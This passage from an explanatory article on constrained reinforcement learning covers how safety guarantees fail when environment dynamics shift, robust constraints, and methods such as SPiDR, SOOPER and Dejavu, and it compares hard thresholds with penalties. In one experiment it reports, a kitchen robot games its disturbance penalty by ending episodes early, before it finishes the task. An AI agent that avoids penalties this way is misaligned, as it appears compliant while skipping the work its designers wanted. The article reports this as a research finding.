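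CVaR, chance constraints, state-wise limits and budgets in the state all use the cost function as given, so they do not help here. A designer can make the cost grow with severity or add a second cost for people, with its own limit. Each addition leaves fewer feasible policies, and with limits of zero on both objects and people, only the basement remains. A general penalty on impact does not require a list of separate costs, but it can stop the robot from doing useful work. The designer can also have someone check for harm using a method not used in training, such as asking the office staff. They would report the lobby problem even though the robot's recorded cost was zero.

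## What happens to the guarantee when the environment changes?

Training algorithms estimate a policy's expected cost in the environment where it trains, so a guarantee that this cost stays within its limit, C(π) ≤ d, covers only that environment. After deployment, the agent's tyres may wear, the floor may get wet, or friction may differ from what was simulated. Each of these is a dynamics shift, a change between training and use in how the environment responds to actions. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the assumption that safety constraints remain valid after deployment as a key limitation of existing methods.

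### The two routes in the rain

In the example with two routes, the vehicle takes the fast route on 44% of trips and just meets its collision limit of 0.10. Suppose rain doubles the collision probability on both routes, from 0.20 to 0.40 on the fast one and from 0.02 to 0.04 on the slow one:

| | Dry | Rain, old policy | Rain, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fast trips | 44% | 44% | 17% |
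| Collision probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Return | 7.78 | 7.78 | 6.67 |

The old policy now causes twice as many collisions as the limit allows. Its return stays the same, so an operator who watches only return will not notice the violation. A retrained agent has to satisfy 0.04 + 0.36p ≤ 0.10, where p is the share of fast trips, so p falls to one in six.

If the risks rise fivefold, the slow route's collision probability reaches the limit of 0.10, and the vehicle can never drive fast. If they rise further, no policy can meet the limit. A shift can also make the old policy too cautious. If the risks halve, always driving fast would just meet the limit and earn 10, but the old policy still earns 7.78.

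### How much cost a small change can add

In a single decision, the added cost is proportional to the change, but over many steps a small change can add much more. To see how much, let ε be the largest change in the next-state distribution for any state and action, measured by total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

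If each step costs between 0 and c_max, the discounted cost of everything that follows a given state is between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ). Now replace the old dynamics with the new ones, one transition at a time. Replacing transition t shifts at most ε of the probability to other next states, so it changes the expected later cost by at most ε · c_max/(1 − γ). Seen from the start of the episode, this change counts for γᵗ. Adding up γ + γ² + γ³ + … gives γ/(1 − γ), and therefore

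|C_new(π) − C_old(π)| ≤ γ · ε · c_max/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, a change of ε = 0.001 per step can add as much as 9.9 to the discounted cost. That is almost four times the usual benchmark limit, which allows an agent to be unsafe on 2.5% of its steps, or a discounted cost of about 2.5.

Some changes come close to this bound. Suppose a robot is never unsafe in training, but on the real floor it has a 0.001 chance at each step of sliding into a ditch and staying there. Its discounted cost rises from 0 to 9.0. If the robot climbs out after one unsafe step, the cost rises only to about 0.1. The bound has to cover the case where the robot stays in the ditch because it must hold however long the harm lasts.

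The change matters only in situations that the agent reaches. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) replaces ε with the average change over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, and adds a term for a change in where episodes start. The same averaging explains the rise in collisions in the rain example. Rain changes the outcome of a fast trip with probability 0.20 and of a slow trip with probability 0.02. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how often the vehicle takes each route, is 0.10, which equals the rise in collisions.

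Total variation is a poor measure for machines that move almost deterministically. If a worn motor carries a robot 1 mm less far at each step, the next state differs every time, so ε is 1 and the bound is 9,900, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use the Wasserstein distance W instead, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound on the added cost is

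γ · L · W/(1 − γ),

where L is the most that the future cost can change per unit of distance between states. If a displacement of 1 mm changes the future cost by at most 0.01, the worn motor adds at most about 1. But L can be very large at the edge of a staircase, where a few millimetres decide whether the robot falls.

### Violations under changed physics

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* that they knew of no earlier study of how changes in the environment affect an agent's ability to meet constraints. They trained an ordinary constrained agent on ten simulated tasks with a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. The agent met each limit on average. They then altered the physics without retraining the agent, for example by lengthening the pole. As the alterations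 grew, return fell and the constrained quantity rose further above its limit.

They also compared algorithms on six tasks, each with nine or ten altered versions the agents had not trained on. Two ordinary constrained algorithms exceeded their limits by 0.18 and 0.19 on average. The limit was 0.1 or 0.115 in the four tasks the paper describes in detail, so an excess of that size would put an agent at well over twice its limit.

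Many robotics teams try to prevent such failures with domain randomisation, which trains the agent in many simulators with different friction, masses and other physical settings. In its constrained form, the average cost over all the simulators has to stay within the limit. In tests by As and colleagues, policies trained this way stayed within their limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on a real remote-controlled race car (five trials per policy) and a real four-legged Unitree Go1 robot (ten trials per policy).

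Meeting a cost limit on average across simulators does not guarantee meeting it in reality, because easy simulators can offset hard ones and because all the simulators may be wrong in the same direction. In an example from As and colleagues, one action leads to a rewarding but costly state with probability 0.5 + ε in every simulator, and another leads there with probability 0.5. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. If the limit equals the simulated cost of the riskier action, the agent chooses that action and exceeds the limit in reality, whichever simulators the designer samples. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 50.5 and the real cost is 51.5. The excess is small, but adding more simulators with the same error cannot remove it.

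Domain randomisation can make constraint violations worse in new environments. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, trained agents on a Safety Gym navigation task with a cost limit of 10 and tested them in 64 new simulated environments. The cost of an agent trained under standard conditions rose from 9.7 to 29.6. The cost of an agent trained with domain randomisation rose from 9.6 to 35.9, and its return rose from 61 to 83. The randomised agent seems to have learned caution that suited its wide range of training conditions but not the new environments.

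### Requiring the limit to hold in a whole set of environments

A robust constraint is a threshold that must hold for every environment in a stated set U:

maximise R(π) subject to C_P(π) ≤ d for every P in U,

where C_P(π) is the policy's expected cost under dynamics P. The designer chooses U, and the guarantee covers a change only if the new dynamics are in the set. Return may refer to the standard environment or to the worst one in U.

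For the two routes, let U contain every increase in risk up to a factor k. The worst case is then always the full increase, so the robust limit amounts to an ordinary limit of 0.10/k in dry weather:

| Largest increase covered (k) | Share of fast trips | Return | Collision probability when dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 7.78 | 0.100 |
| 1.5 | 26% | 7.04 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 17% | 6.67 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 7% | 6.30 | 0.033 |
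| 5 | 0% | 6.00 | 0.020 |

A designer who prepares for doubled risks gives up 1.11 points of return, or 14%, on every dry day. If the designer prepares for more than a fivefold increase, the problem has no solution, even if the weather never gets that bad.

In long tasks, the worst case is hard to compute. The usual simplification, called rectangularity, lets the worst dynamics vary independently for each state and action. In the cart and pole example, the pole could be long at one moment and short at the next. This makes the calculation tractable, but the agent earns even less return because it is guarding against environments that cannot exist.

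Mankowitz and colleagues approximated the worst case with three altered versions of each task. Their agents acted only in the standard simulator. At every step the program also computed where the same action would have led in each altered version, and used the most pessimistic of the resulting value estimates. The next table gives the mean return in the unseen versions, with the mean excess over the limit in brackets:

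| Base algorithm | Ordinary limit | Robust limit | Robust limit and robust return |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG | 673 (0.18) | 684 (0.11) | 734 (0.10) |
| DMPO | 599 (0.19) | 674 (0.12) | 752 (0.10) |

Robust training cut the excess by a little under half and did not reduce return, since the ordinary agents also did worse at their tasks once the physics changed. But an average excess of 0.10 is about as large as the limit in the four tasks described in detail. Training on three altered versions did not prepare the agents for everything in the test. In one walker task, however, the robust agents kept their cost far below the limit. Mankowitz and colleagues take this as a sign that such agents can be too conservative.

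They also tried averaging the return over the altered versions instead of using the worst return, while keeping the robust limit. With D4PG this gave a return of 723 and an excess of 0.12, but results tended to be worse when the changes were large.

### Why a multiplier can fail under a robust limit

The Lagrangian method works for an ordinary CMDP because the best return is a concave function of the constraint limit. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that robust constraints can break this property. Their example has two states, which we can picture as a robot's workplace and a service station.

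The robot earns a point for every step at work. At work it can stay put or try to leave for the station, and an attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step at the station it always returns. The constraint requires a minimum discounted number of visits to the station, whatever the unknown probability is, and γ is 0.5. For return, the worst case is a success probability of 0.75, because the robot then spends more time away from work. For the constraint, the worst case is 0.25. If the robot tries to leave with probability p at each step at work, the two worst-case totals are

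return = 16/(8 + 3p)  and  visits = 2p/(8 + p).

The paper prints a duality gap of 21/22 for a minimum of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9 of a visit. With a feasible minimum of 0.1, the same formulas still give a gap, though a much smaller one:

| Chance of trying to leave (p) | Worst-case return | Worst-case visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 |

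The best feasible policy has p = 0.42 and a return of 1.727. The dual problem gives 1.755, which lies on the straight line between the first and last rows. At the dual's multiplier of about 2.45, never leaving and always trying to leave both score 1.755 on the penalised objective, while the best feasible policy scores only 1.727. A learner that maximises this objective therefore moves away from the best feasible policy, towards one that never visits the station or one that tries to leave at every opportunity, whereas in the ordinary problem with two routes the right mixture tied with the extremes. Ma, Chen and colleagues add that a multiplier method may still converge despite such a gap.

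The gap disappears if the robot can draw a policy at random at the start of each episode. If it always tries to leave in 45% of episodes and never does in the others, it guarantees 0.1 visits and a worst-case return of 1.755. Every such mixture has a matching memoryless policy in a CMDP with known dynamics, but when the dynamics are unknown, the matching policy would depend on the unknown probability, so no single memoryless policy works for all cases. Ma, Chen and colleagues note that a 2024 proof restores strong duality by considering a different class of policies.

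Their own algorithm, RRPO, works without multipliers. At each update, it estimates the worst-case return and the worst-case value of every constraint. If a constraint falls short by more than a tolerance, the update improves that constraint's value. If the policy is feasible, the algorithm stores it and requires later policies to earn about as much. If return then drops too far, the update improves return. RRPO outputs the best feasible policy it found.

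After T updates, both the lost return and the permitted shortfall on constraints are at most of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to the width of the uncertainty set. More training does not remove the second term, so the guarantee is weakest for the largest changes. An earlier version of the paper omitted this term, and the authors corrected the error after a public discussion with other researchers.

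In a small grid world, RRPO learned a longer route that stayed safe when the floor became slippery, while a non-robust method learned the shortest route. In another task, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit. When the experimenters raised gravity by 20%, RRPO broke the limit much less often than the non-robust method. These tests are small, and the designers had anticipated the worst case.

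### Tightening the limit where simulators disagree

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, keeps domain randomisation and the usual training algorithms but raises the cost wherever the simulators disagree. At each step, several simulators with different physical settings predict the next state. The variance of their predictions, v(s, a), goes into the training cost:

c′(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a).

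The designer sets λ, which here weights uncertainty and is not a Lagrange multiplier. Moving the second term to the other side of the constraint shows what this does to the threshold:

expected cost in simulation ≤ d − λ · (expected discounted disagreement).

The margin therefore depends on the policy. An agent that stays where the simulators agree keeps almost its full allowance, while one that relies on manoeuvres they disagree about gets a tighter limit. In the route example, suppose disagreement adds 0.10 to the fast route's estimated collision risk and 0.01 to the slow route's. The agent then drives fast on 26% of trips and earns 7.04. It stays within the limit as long as the real risks rise by no more than those amounts. If rain doubles the risks, the fast route's risk rises by 0.20, and the overall collision probability reaches 0.13, which is over the limit.

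As and colleagues prove that the policy stays within its limit in reality if the added cost is at least as large as the effect of the mismatch everywhere. Nobody can check this in advance, because both L and the distance to the real dynamics are unknown. Disagreement among the simulators is a reasonable substitute if reality resembles some blend of them. A further theorem supports it under that assumption, but with a remainder for the part of the mismatch that disagreement cannot reveal. For example, if none of the simulators includes ice, their predictions for an icy road will agree but be wrong.

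SPiDR did better in experiments than this objection suggests. It met the limit on both the real race car and the real Go1. On the car, it earned more reward than plain domain randomisation, which drove faster and often overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR lost about as much reward as domain randomisation did between simulation and reality, and it completed every trial without falling. RAMU, a robust method run with its default settings, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. In a separate test, policies were trained in one car simulator and tested in another that included effects missing from the first, and only SPiDR stayed within the limit. However, SPiDR depends on a suitable λ, and Tangri and Calliess report that their own SPiDR runs needed a penalty tuned to each target environment.

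### Starting cautiously and relaxing

A fixed margin reduces return even after the agent has had time to identify its environment. Han and Feng's method reduces the margin as evidence comes in. During training, a neural network learns to summarise the environment in a short list of numbers from the transitions the agent has seen, and the policy takes this summary as input. The agent also learns the distribution of future costs for each action, not only the average. Early in deployment, it judges actions by the upper part of that distribution, above a quantile η. As the summary becomes more accurate, η falls and the agent accepts more risk.

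Han and Feng's theory has the same form as SPiDR's. An inaccurate summary can add at most L times its error to the cost, so the cost stays within its limit if caution reduces it by at least that much. They assume that the real environment lies within the range used in training and does not change, and they estimate in advance, from simulations, how much caution is needed. Their existence theorem applies only after the agent has collected a minimum amount of real data, so it doesn't cover the first moments of deployment, when the summary is least accurate.

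The table gives the mean return for each of five methods in new simulated environments, with the mean cost in brackets. A dagger marks a mean cost above the limit.

| Training method | Navigation, limit 10 | Driving, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conditions only | 91 (29.6)† | 284 (31.0)† |
| Domain randomisation | 83 (35.9)† | 405 (21.6)† |
| Adversarial observations | 13 (24.1)† | 366 (27.8)† |
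| SPiDR | 43 (11.2)† | 280 (18.5) |
| Han and Feng's method | 50 (8.9) | 365 (16.8) |

Han and Feng's method is the only one that stays within the cost limit on both tasks. In navigation, its return is 46% lower than that of the agent trained under standard conditions, but that agent incurs about three times the permitted cost, so the gap overstates how much return is lost by meeting the limit. A fairer comparison would be with the best policy trained directly in the new environments under the same limit, which the experiment did not include. In driving, the standard deviations of return range from 161 to 276, too large to rank the methods reliably by return.

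The adversarial method trains the agent on deliberately distorted observations. In navigation, it lost most of its return and still had a cost of more than twice the limit, which shows that pessimism about the wrong thing can be useless. SPiDR exceeded the navigation limit by about 12%, although Han and Feng observed that its agent sometimes stopped completely to avoid cost.

With the gradual adjustment, the agent's cost stayed below the limit throughout. When the agent instead acted on average cost from the start, its cost began above the limit and fell as it gathered data. All of these results come from simulation, including the tests that stood in for the real world.

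### Learning on the job with a safe fallback

An agent can learn directly in the real environment if it starts with a cautious policy that is safe there. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOOPER, a method that starts from such a policy, called the prior. The designer can train the prior in a simulator, for instance with SPiDR, or on recorded data.

Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it took the action and then switched to the prior. If the total is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise it hands control to the prior. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 15, and discounting is negligible. If the estimate is 8, the total is 23 and the agent takes the action. If it is 11, the total is 26 and the prior takes over.

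The pessimistic estimate comes from a model of the environment that the agent learns from its own experience. The more uncertain the model, the higher the estimate and the earlier the switch. The agent trains inside this model, where an episode ends whenever the prior would have taken over. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the prior's remaining return, so it learns to avoid the switch only when doing so brings a higher return. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations encourages it to collect data that will allow bolder behaviour later.

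Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. The total return lost over N episodes grows more slowly than N, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The agent initially loses as much return as the prior does, then recovers it as it learns.

The proof relies on demanding assumptions. The true dynamics must be in the agent's initial set of plausible models, and the prior policy must be safe under every model in that set. The prior policy's expected future cost must also be no higher than the optimal policy's from every state, including states the prior policy would never have entered. A policy that drives slowly from the start, for example, may be unable to recover from a skid. The dynamics must also be smooth and unchanging, with known constants.

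In five simulated tasks, the experimenters trained priors under altered physics and then let the agents continue learning under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning in all five, and no other method that stayed within it got a clearly higher reward. SOOPER was also tested on a real race car that had to reach a target behind three tyres. Averaged over five repetitions, it met the constraint after every round of learning and ended with about twice the prior's reward.

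### Testing a new policy without running it

An operator may prefer to train policies in the simulator and decide separately whether each new one is safe enough to use. In November 2026, Tangri and Calliess published Dejavu, a test for making this decision. It uses only recordings of a safe policy already in use, so the new policy doesn't act in the real environment until it has passed.

The test reweights the recordings. Suppose the current policy takes the fast route on one trip in six, and a new one would take it on four in nine. Each recorded fast trip is weighted by the ratio of the new probability to the current one, which is 2.67, and each slow trip by the corresponding ratio, 0.67. In the rain, the current policy has fast collisions on 6.7% of all trips and slow collisions on 3.3%. The weighted sum is 2.67 × 0.067 + 0.67 × 0.033 = 0.20, which is the new policy's true collision probability.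 The operator learns, without running the new policy, that it would break the limit. In a longer task, the weight is the product of these ratios over all steps so far.

Because the estimate is noisy, Dejavu computes an upper confidence bound on the new policy's cost and approves the policy only if the bound is within the limit. The bound remains valid however often the operator checks it, so testing can stop as soon as there is enough evidence. A policy whose cost is exactly at the limit can never pass. The closer a policy's cost is to the limit, the more recordings the test needs. When noise dominates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of recordings.

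In dry weather, for example, a policy that drives fast on 30% of trips has a collision probability of 0.074. With the error budget from the experiments, the paper's lower bound implies that approval takes at least about 1,300 recorded trips on average. This policy's return is 7.2, compared with 7.78 for the best feasible policy, so the need for a gap lowers the return somewhat.

If each test has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, an operator who keeps testing will eventually approve one. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed total probability of error among all future tests, starting with shares of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. When a test approves a policy, its share is added back for later tests. The experiments allowed 7.5% for all the tests and 2.5% for the chance that the original policy was unsafe, so the probability of ever deploying a policy that breaks the limit is at most 10%, however many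 updates follow.

This guarantee does not depend on the quality of the simulator. A poor simulator produces policies with little or no margin below the real limit, so approval takes longer or never comes. Tangri and Calliess's guarantee does require recordings from independent episodes and a known ceiling on the weights. When a weight exceeds the ceiling, the program cuts it off at the ceiling, which can make a policy look safer than it is.

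Dejavu stayed within its error limit in all three simulated tasks, each run with 20 random seeds and a deliberately optimistic training simulator. It earned more reward than SPiDR, which also remained safe. A testing method from 2015 was safe too but hardly improved on the original policy. CPO, which learned directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that exceeded the limit. The comparison with SPiDR is uneven because SPiDR used no data from the target environment, while Dejavu used up to ten million steps in two tasks and one million in the third.

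### Changes after deployment

Dejavu's guarantee covers an unlimited number of policy updates but only one real environment. Tangri and Calliess assume that the environment's dynamics stay fixed, and list changing dynamics as future work. The theory behind SPiDR, SOOPER, and Han and Feng's method also assumes a single real environment that the designer doesn't know exactly. If a vehicle passes its test in summer, that is no evidence that it would pass in winter.

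When the environment changes during use, even an agent that adapts can temporarily break the limit. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes these violations to changes that outpace the agent's ability to adapt. In the route example, an operator needs about 100 trips to distinguish a collision rate of 0.20 from one of 0.10, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the change. Over those trips, the old policy causes about ten more collisions than the limit allows. A Lagrange multiplier that keeps updating during use would also react late.

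An agent that adapts to new conditions can also forget how to handle old ones. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) focuses on this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in agents that face abrupt changes between tasks under cost limits. For example, a vehicle that learns to drive on ice may have to relearn dry roads in spring. Storing a tested policy for each known condition would avoid this, provided the vehicle can tell which condition it is in. Han and Feng suggest adding a detector for sudden changes, such as a move from dry to icy pavement.

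A forecast would allow the agent to act before the first extra collision. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* proposes generating constraints from predicted conditions. With a reliable rain warning, the vehicle could cut its fast trips from 44% to 17% before the road gets wet and go back to 44% afterwards, so it would lose return only on wet days. If the forecast misses the rain, the vehicle is back at 0.20.

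## Do hard thresholds protect better than smooth penalties?

If the aim is to keep harm at or below a particular level, a threshold protects better than a fixed penalty per unit of harm. It has no clear advantage over a smooth penalty that includes the same threshold. People call both alternatives "penalties", but evidence against one may not apply to the other.

Fixed penalties and Lagrange multipliers apply the same rate to every unit of cost, although training adjusts a multiplier's rate to meet the limit d. A curved penalty becomes steeper as cost grows, usually around d. Researchers call it a barrier penalty if it starts to rise before cost reaches d.

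### The two routes at a constant price

In the route example, the fast route has a return of 10 and a collision probability of 0.20, the slow route has 6 and 0.02, and the limit on collision probability is 0.10. With a fixed penalty of 20 per collision, the fast route is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the slow one 6 − 0.4 = 5.6, so the agent always drives fast and collides at twice the permitted rate. With a penalty of 25, the values are 5 and 5.5, so it always drives slowly and collisions fall by nine-tenths. No penalty reliably gives 0.10, because the agent always prefers one route except at about 22.2, where the two tie.

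Now let rain double both collision probabilities and retrain the agent. With a penalty of 20, the fast route is worth only 10 − 8 = 2 and the slow one 5.2, so the agent switches to the slow route:

| | Dry: collisions | Dry: return | Rain: collisions | Rain: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.04 | 6 |
| Penalty of 25 | 0.02 | 6 | 0.04 | 6 |
| Limit of 0.10 | 0.10 | 7.78 | 0.10 | 6.67 |

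The agent with the penalty of 20 has fewer collisions when the road is more dangerous, because each fast trip now brings a larger expected penalty. The agent with the limit has the same collision rate in dry weather and in rain. Without retraining, the agent that learned to drive fast in dry weather would keep doing so in the rain, with a collision probability of 0.40.

Suppose each collision does as much harm as losing 20 points of return. Subtracting that harm, the penalty of 20 gives a net return of 6 in dry weather and 5.2 in rain, while the limit gives 5.78 and 4.67. The limit does worse in dry weather because it forbids fast trips that are worth their risk, and worse in rain because it allows some that are not. But if the operator loses its licence when the collision rate exceeds 0.10, a penalty of 20 does not protect it in dry weather.

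### Prices against quantities

Regulators face a similar choice between taxing pollution and capping it. The tax corresponds to the penalty weight, and the cap to the cost limit. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) works out which leads to a smaller loss when the regulator must set the tax or the cap before knowing what it will cost firms to pollute less.

Suppose the designer aims for the level of cost at which, on average, one more unit adds as much return as damage. The true extra return differs from its average by a random amount θ, with variance σ². Near the target, the extra return from one more unit falls by s with each further unit, and the extra damage rises by m. A limit holds cost at the target whatever θ turns out to be. A fixed penalty lets cost move by θ/s, to where the extra return again equals the penalty. That move adds θ²/(2s) to return, net of the penalty, but does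 mθ²/(2s²) more damage than the penalty accounts for. On average, therefore,

advantage of the penalty over the limit = σ²(s − m)/(2s²).

Weitzman's version is σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²), where C″ corresponds to s and B″ to −m. The penalty loses less than the limit if s is larger than m, and more if s is smaller.

For example, suppose the office robot's target is four knocked objects per shift, and s is 0.5. At the target, one more knock allows three extra deliveries on a busy day and one on a quiet day, so σ² is 1. Under a fixed penalty of two deliveries per knock, the robot knocks over six objects on busy days and two on quiet days. If every object does the same damage, m is zero and the penalty is better by one delivery per shift. If the damage from each additional object rises by the equivalent of one delivery, m is 1 and the limit is better by one delivery per shift. Vases are close to the first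 case, while a power line near its thermal rating is closer to the second, since a little more current can do much more damage.

The two routes are an extreme case. Each unit of collision probability adds 22.2 to return regardless of how much the agent has already used, so s is zero and the formula has no finite value. Any error in the penalty weight makes the agent use only one of the routes.

The analogy between Weitzman's firms and a trained agent is weakest on timing. The firms know their own costs and respond to a tax at once. A trained agent responds to a change in conditions only if it can observe the change and has learned what to do about it, or if someone retrains it. To set the right penalty, the designer also has to know the average damage per unit of the quantity being limited, and not having that figure was one reason to use a limit.

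### A problem that no fixed weight can solve

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position* (2025, since revised) that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason is that the right penalty weight may not exist. Their small example minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. As x grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the best x is the one where sin x = ε. For ε = 0.6, this gives a loss of 0.8.

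With a fixed weight c, we minimise cos x + c · sin x. This curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is 0 and meets the limit, but the loss is as high as it can be. The correct Lagrange multiplier for ε = 0.6 is 0.75. At that weight, the right answer scores 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25, the worst of any x.

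Ordinary multiplier updates fail here too, because x either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at one end, depending on ε. Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer for limits from 0.1 to 0.8 only after damping the multiplier with a strong proportional term, as in the PID rule. They note that this damping is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty on violations to the usual Lagrangian. The method that solves their example therefore combines a threshold with a curved penalty.

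The cosine example applies only partly to reinforcement learning. It better describes a system that has to commit to one setting, such as a single classifier or a deterministic policy. If an agent can choose x at random and only averages matter, it can pick π/2 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The average sine is then 0.6, which meets the limit, and the average loss is 0.4 instead of 0.8. A fixed penalty still fails when the best policy is a mixture, but because of a tie, as in the two-route example.

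### How many settings work

Even where a suitable weight exists, the designer has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 400 points, half in each of two classes. They required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%, although the data favour about 50%. They tried 20 values from 0 to 100, first as fixed penalty weights and then as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier that started at zero. A selection of the results shows the contrast:

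| Value | As a fixed weight: probability | Accuracy | As a step size: probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

Fifteen of the 20 step sizes came within one percentage point of the target, while none of the 20 fixed weights did. The other five step sizes were too small for the multiplier to grow enough in the time available.

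A fixed weight may still work for this classifier. In nearly all the successful runs the multiplier settled at 1.83, which lies between two of the tested weights, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search in that interval might find a suitable weight, but they report no run at 1.83, the obvious value to try. The test does show that the step size needs much less precise tuning than the weight. Step sizes from about 0.002 to 100 all worked, a range of more than 40,000 to one, while any suitable weight must lie between 1 and 2.15, a range of about two to one.

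In another test, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active. It took seven full training runs to find a penalty that brought the share of active weights within one percentage point of 50%. But training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven, and a run with only 25% of the weights active met the limit with 99.97% accuracy. A designer who wanted only to comply could have stopped at the first penalty that was large enough. The longer search is worthwhile when overshooting the limit makes the result worse, as it did for the earlier classifier.

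Adjusting a multiplier made each run only about 5% slower for the classifier and 2% slower for the network. However, an adjusted multiplier does not always reach its target on the first attempt. In Spoor and colleagues' robot tasks, the PID rule exceeded the limit in as many cases as a fixed multiplier chosen in an earlier sweep to match it.

### Requirements, preferences and accountability

Ramirez and colleagues also favour hard thresholds because a stated level gives others something to check and contest. Raising a collision limit from 0.10 to 0.15 openly permits more collisions, whereas lowering a penalty weight from 25 to 20 looks like routine tuning, though it may permit many more.

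This is a good argument for stating a level, but it does not settle how to train. If every agent has to meet a published limit in testing, training with a fixed weight is just one way to produce candidates, and nobody can quietly relax the requirement by changing the weight.

The paper answers five objections to its position. It largely accepts that a penalty suits a quantity with no clear cut-off, such as a mild preference for smooth movement, where a sharp limit would be arbitrary. It also addresses the objections that fixed penalties are convenient and often good enough. It replies that multipliers fit into much the same training software, and that an acceptable compromise can still violate the limit.

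The other two objections concern whether constrained training works. The first is that constraints estimated from small batches of data are noisy, and multipliers may oscillate or diverge. Damping helps but adds settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a penalised problem is just as noisy and irregular, and only moves the difficulty into choosing the weight. They are right about the task itself, but a fixed weight at least keeps the learner's objective from changing during training. The second objection is that a model can meet its limit on training data and break it on new data. They reply that penalties don't prevent this either, so it is no reason to prefer either method.

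### A kitchen robot and a limit of zero

An experiment with a simulated kitchen robot seems to favour fixed penalties. Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, trained a robot to pick up an object and carry it to another place in the room. The penalty was 15 times any increase in the total distance of the other objects from their starting positions, and the robot got the penalty back if it returned them. The table gives average results over five training runs, each with 45 million frames of experience, in kitchens and with objects that the robot had not seen in training:

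| Training | Task completed | Completed without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Fixed penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Multiplier starting at 1 | 30.8% | 15.2% |
| Multiplier starting at 15 | 0% | 0% |
| No penalty, then the fixed penalty | 80.1% | 46.5% |

The best method was to train without a penalty for the first 20 million frames and with one for the remaining 25 million. When the penalty applied from the start, most runs failed in the same way, because the robot learned to avoid the penalty before it learned the task. It picked up the object, which earned a bonus, and ended the episode a few steps later, before it could disturb anything else.

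The comparison with the multiplier is less informative than it looks because Ni and colleagues gave only the fixed penalty a period of penalty-free training. Among agents that faced a penalty from the start, the multiplier that began at 1 did somewhat better than the fixed penalty. Ni and colleagues also tuned the fixed weight on a separate set of kitchens but tried only two starting values for the multiplier. Starting the multiplier at zero, which Ramirez and colleagues describe as typical, would have given the robot a lighter penalty early on, much like the successful schedule.

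Ni and colleagues also set an unusually strict limit, requiring the expected disturbance to be at most zero. Since total disturbance cannot be negative, the multiplier could rise but never fall, so the version that began at 15 was always at least as strict as the fixed penalty. Slater's condition also failed, because no policy could keep the expected disturbance strictly below the limit. Yet an episode counted as free of disturbance in the test if the other objects ended within about a centimetre of their starting positions in total. A small positive limit would have matched this test better and allowed the multiplier to fall.

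The experiment is therefore better evidence about when to introduce a penalty than about whether to use a threshold. Even the best robot disturbed something in about 42% of the episodes in which it completed its task, so all five versions would fail a requirement to leave the kitchen undisturbed.

### What a curve around the limit does

A penalty on violations alone behaves very differently from a fixed penalty. Suppose the agent on the two routes receives a penalty of w times the amount by which its average collision probability exceeds 0.10, and no penalty below that. With w = 25, it increases its share of fast trips until the collision probability reaches 0.10, then stops because more fast trips would add more penalty than reward. Any w above 22.2 gives the same result, so the designer needs a large enough weight, not an exact one. With w = 20, the agent still always drives fast. Ramirez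 and colleagues explicitly exclude penalties on violations from their criticism.

A barrier penalty starts before the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* uses a logarithmic curve. With g = C(π) − d, the penalty is

−(1/τ) · log(−g) if g ≤ −1/τ²,

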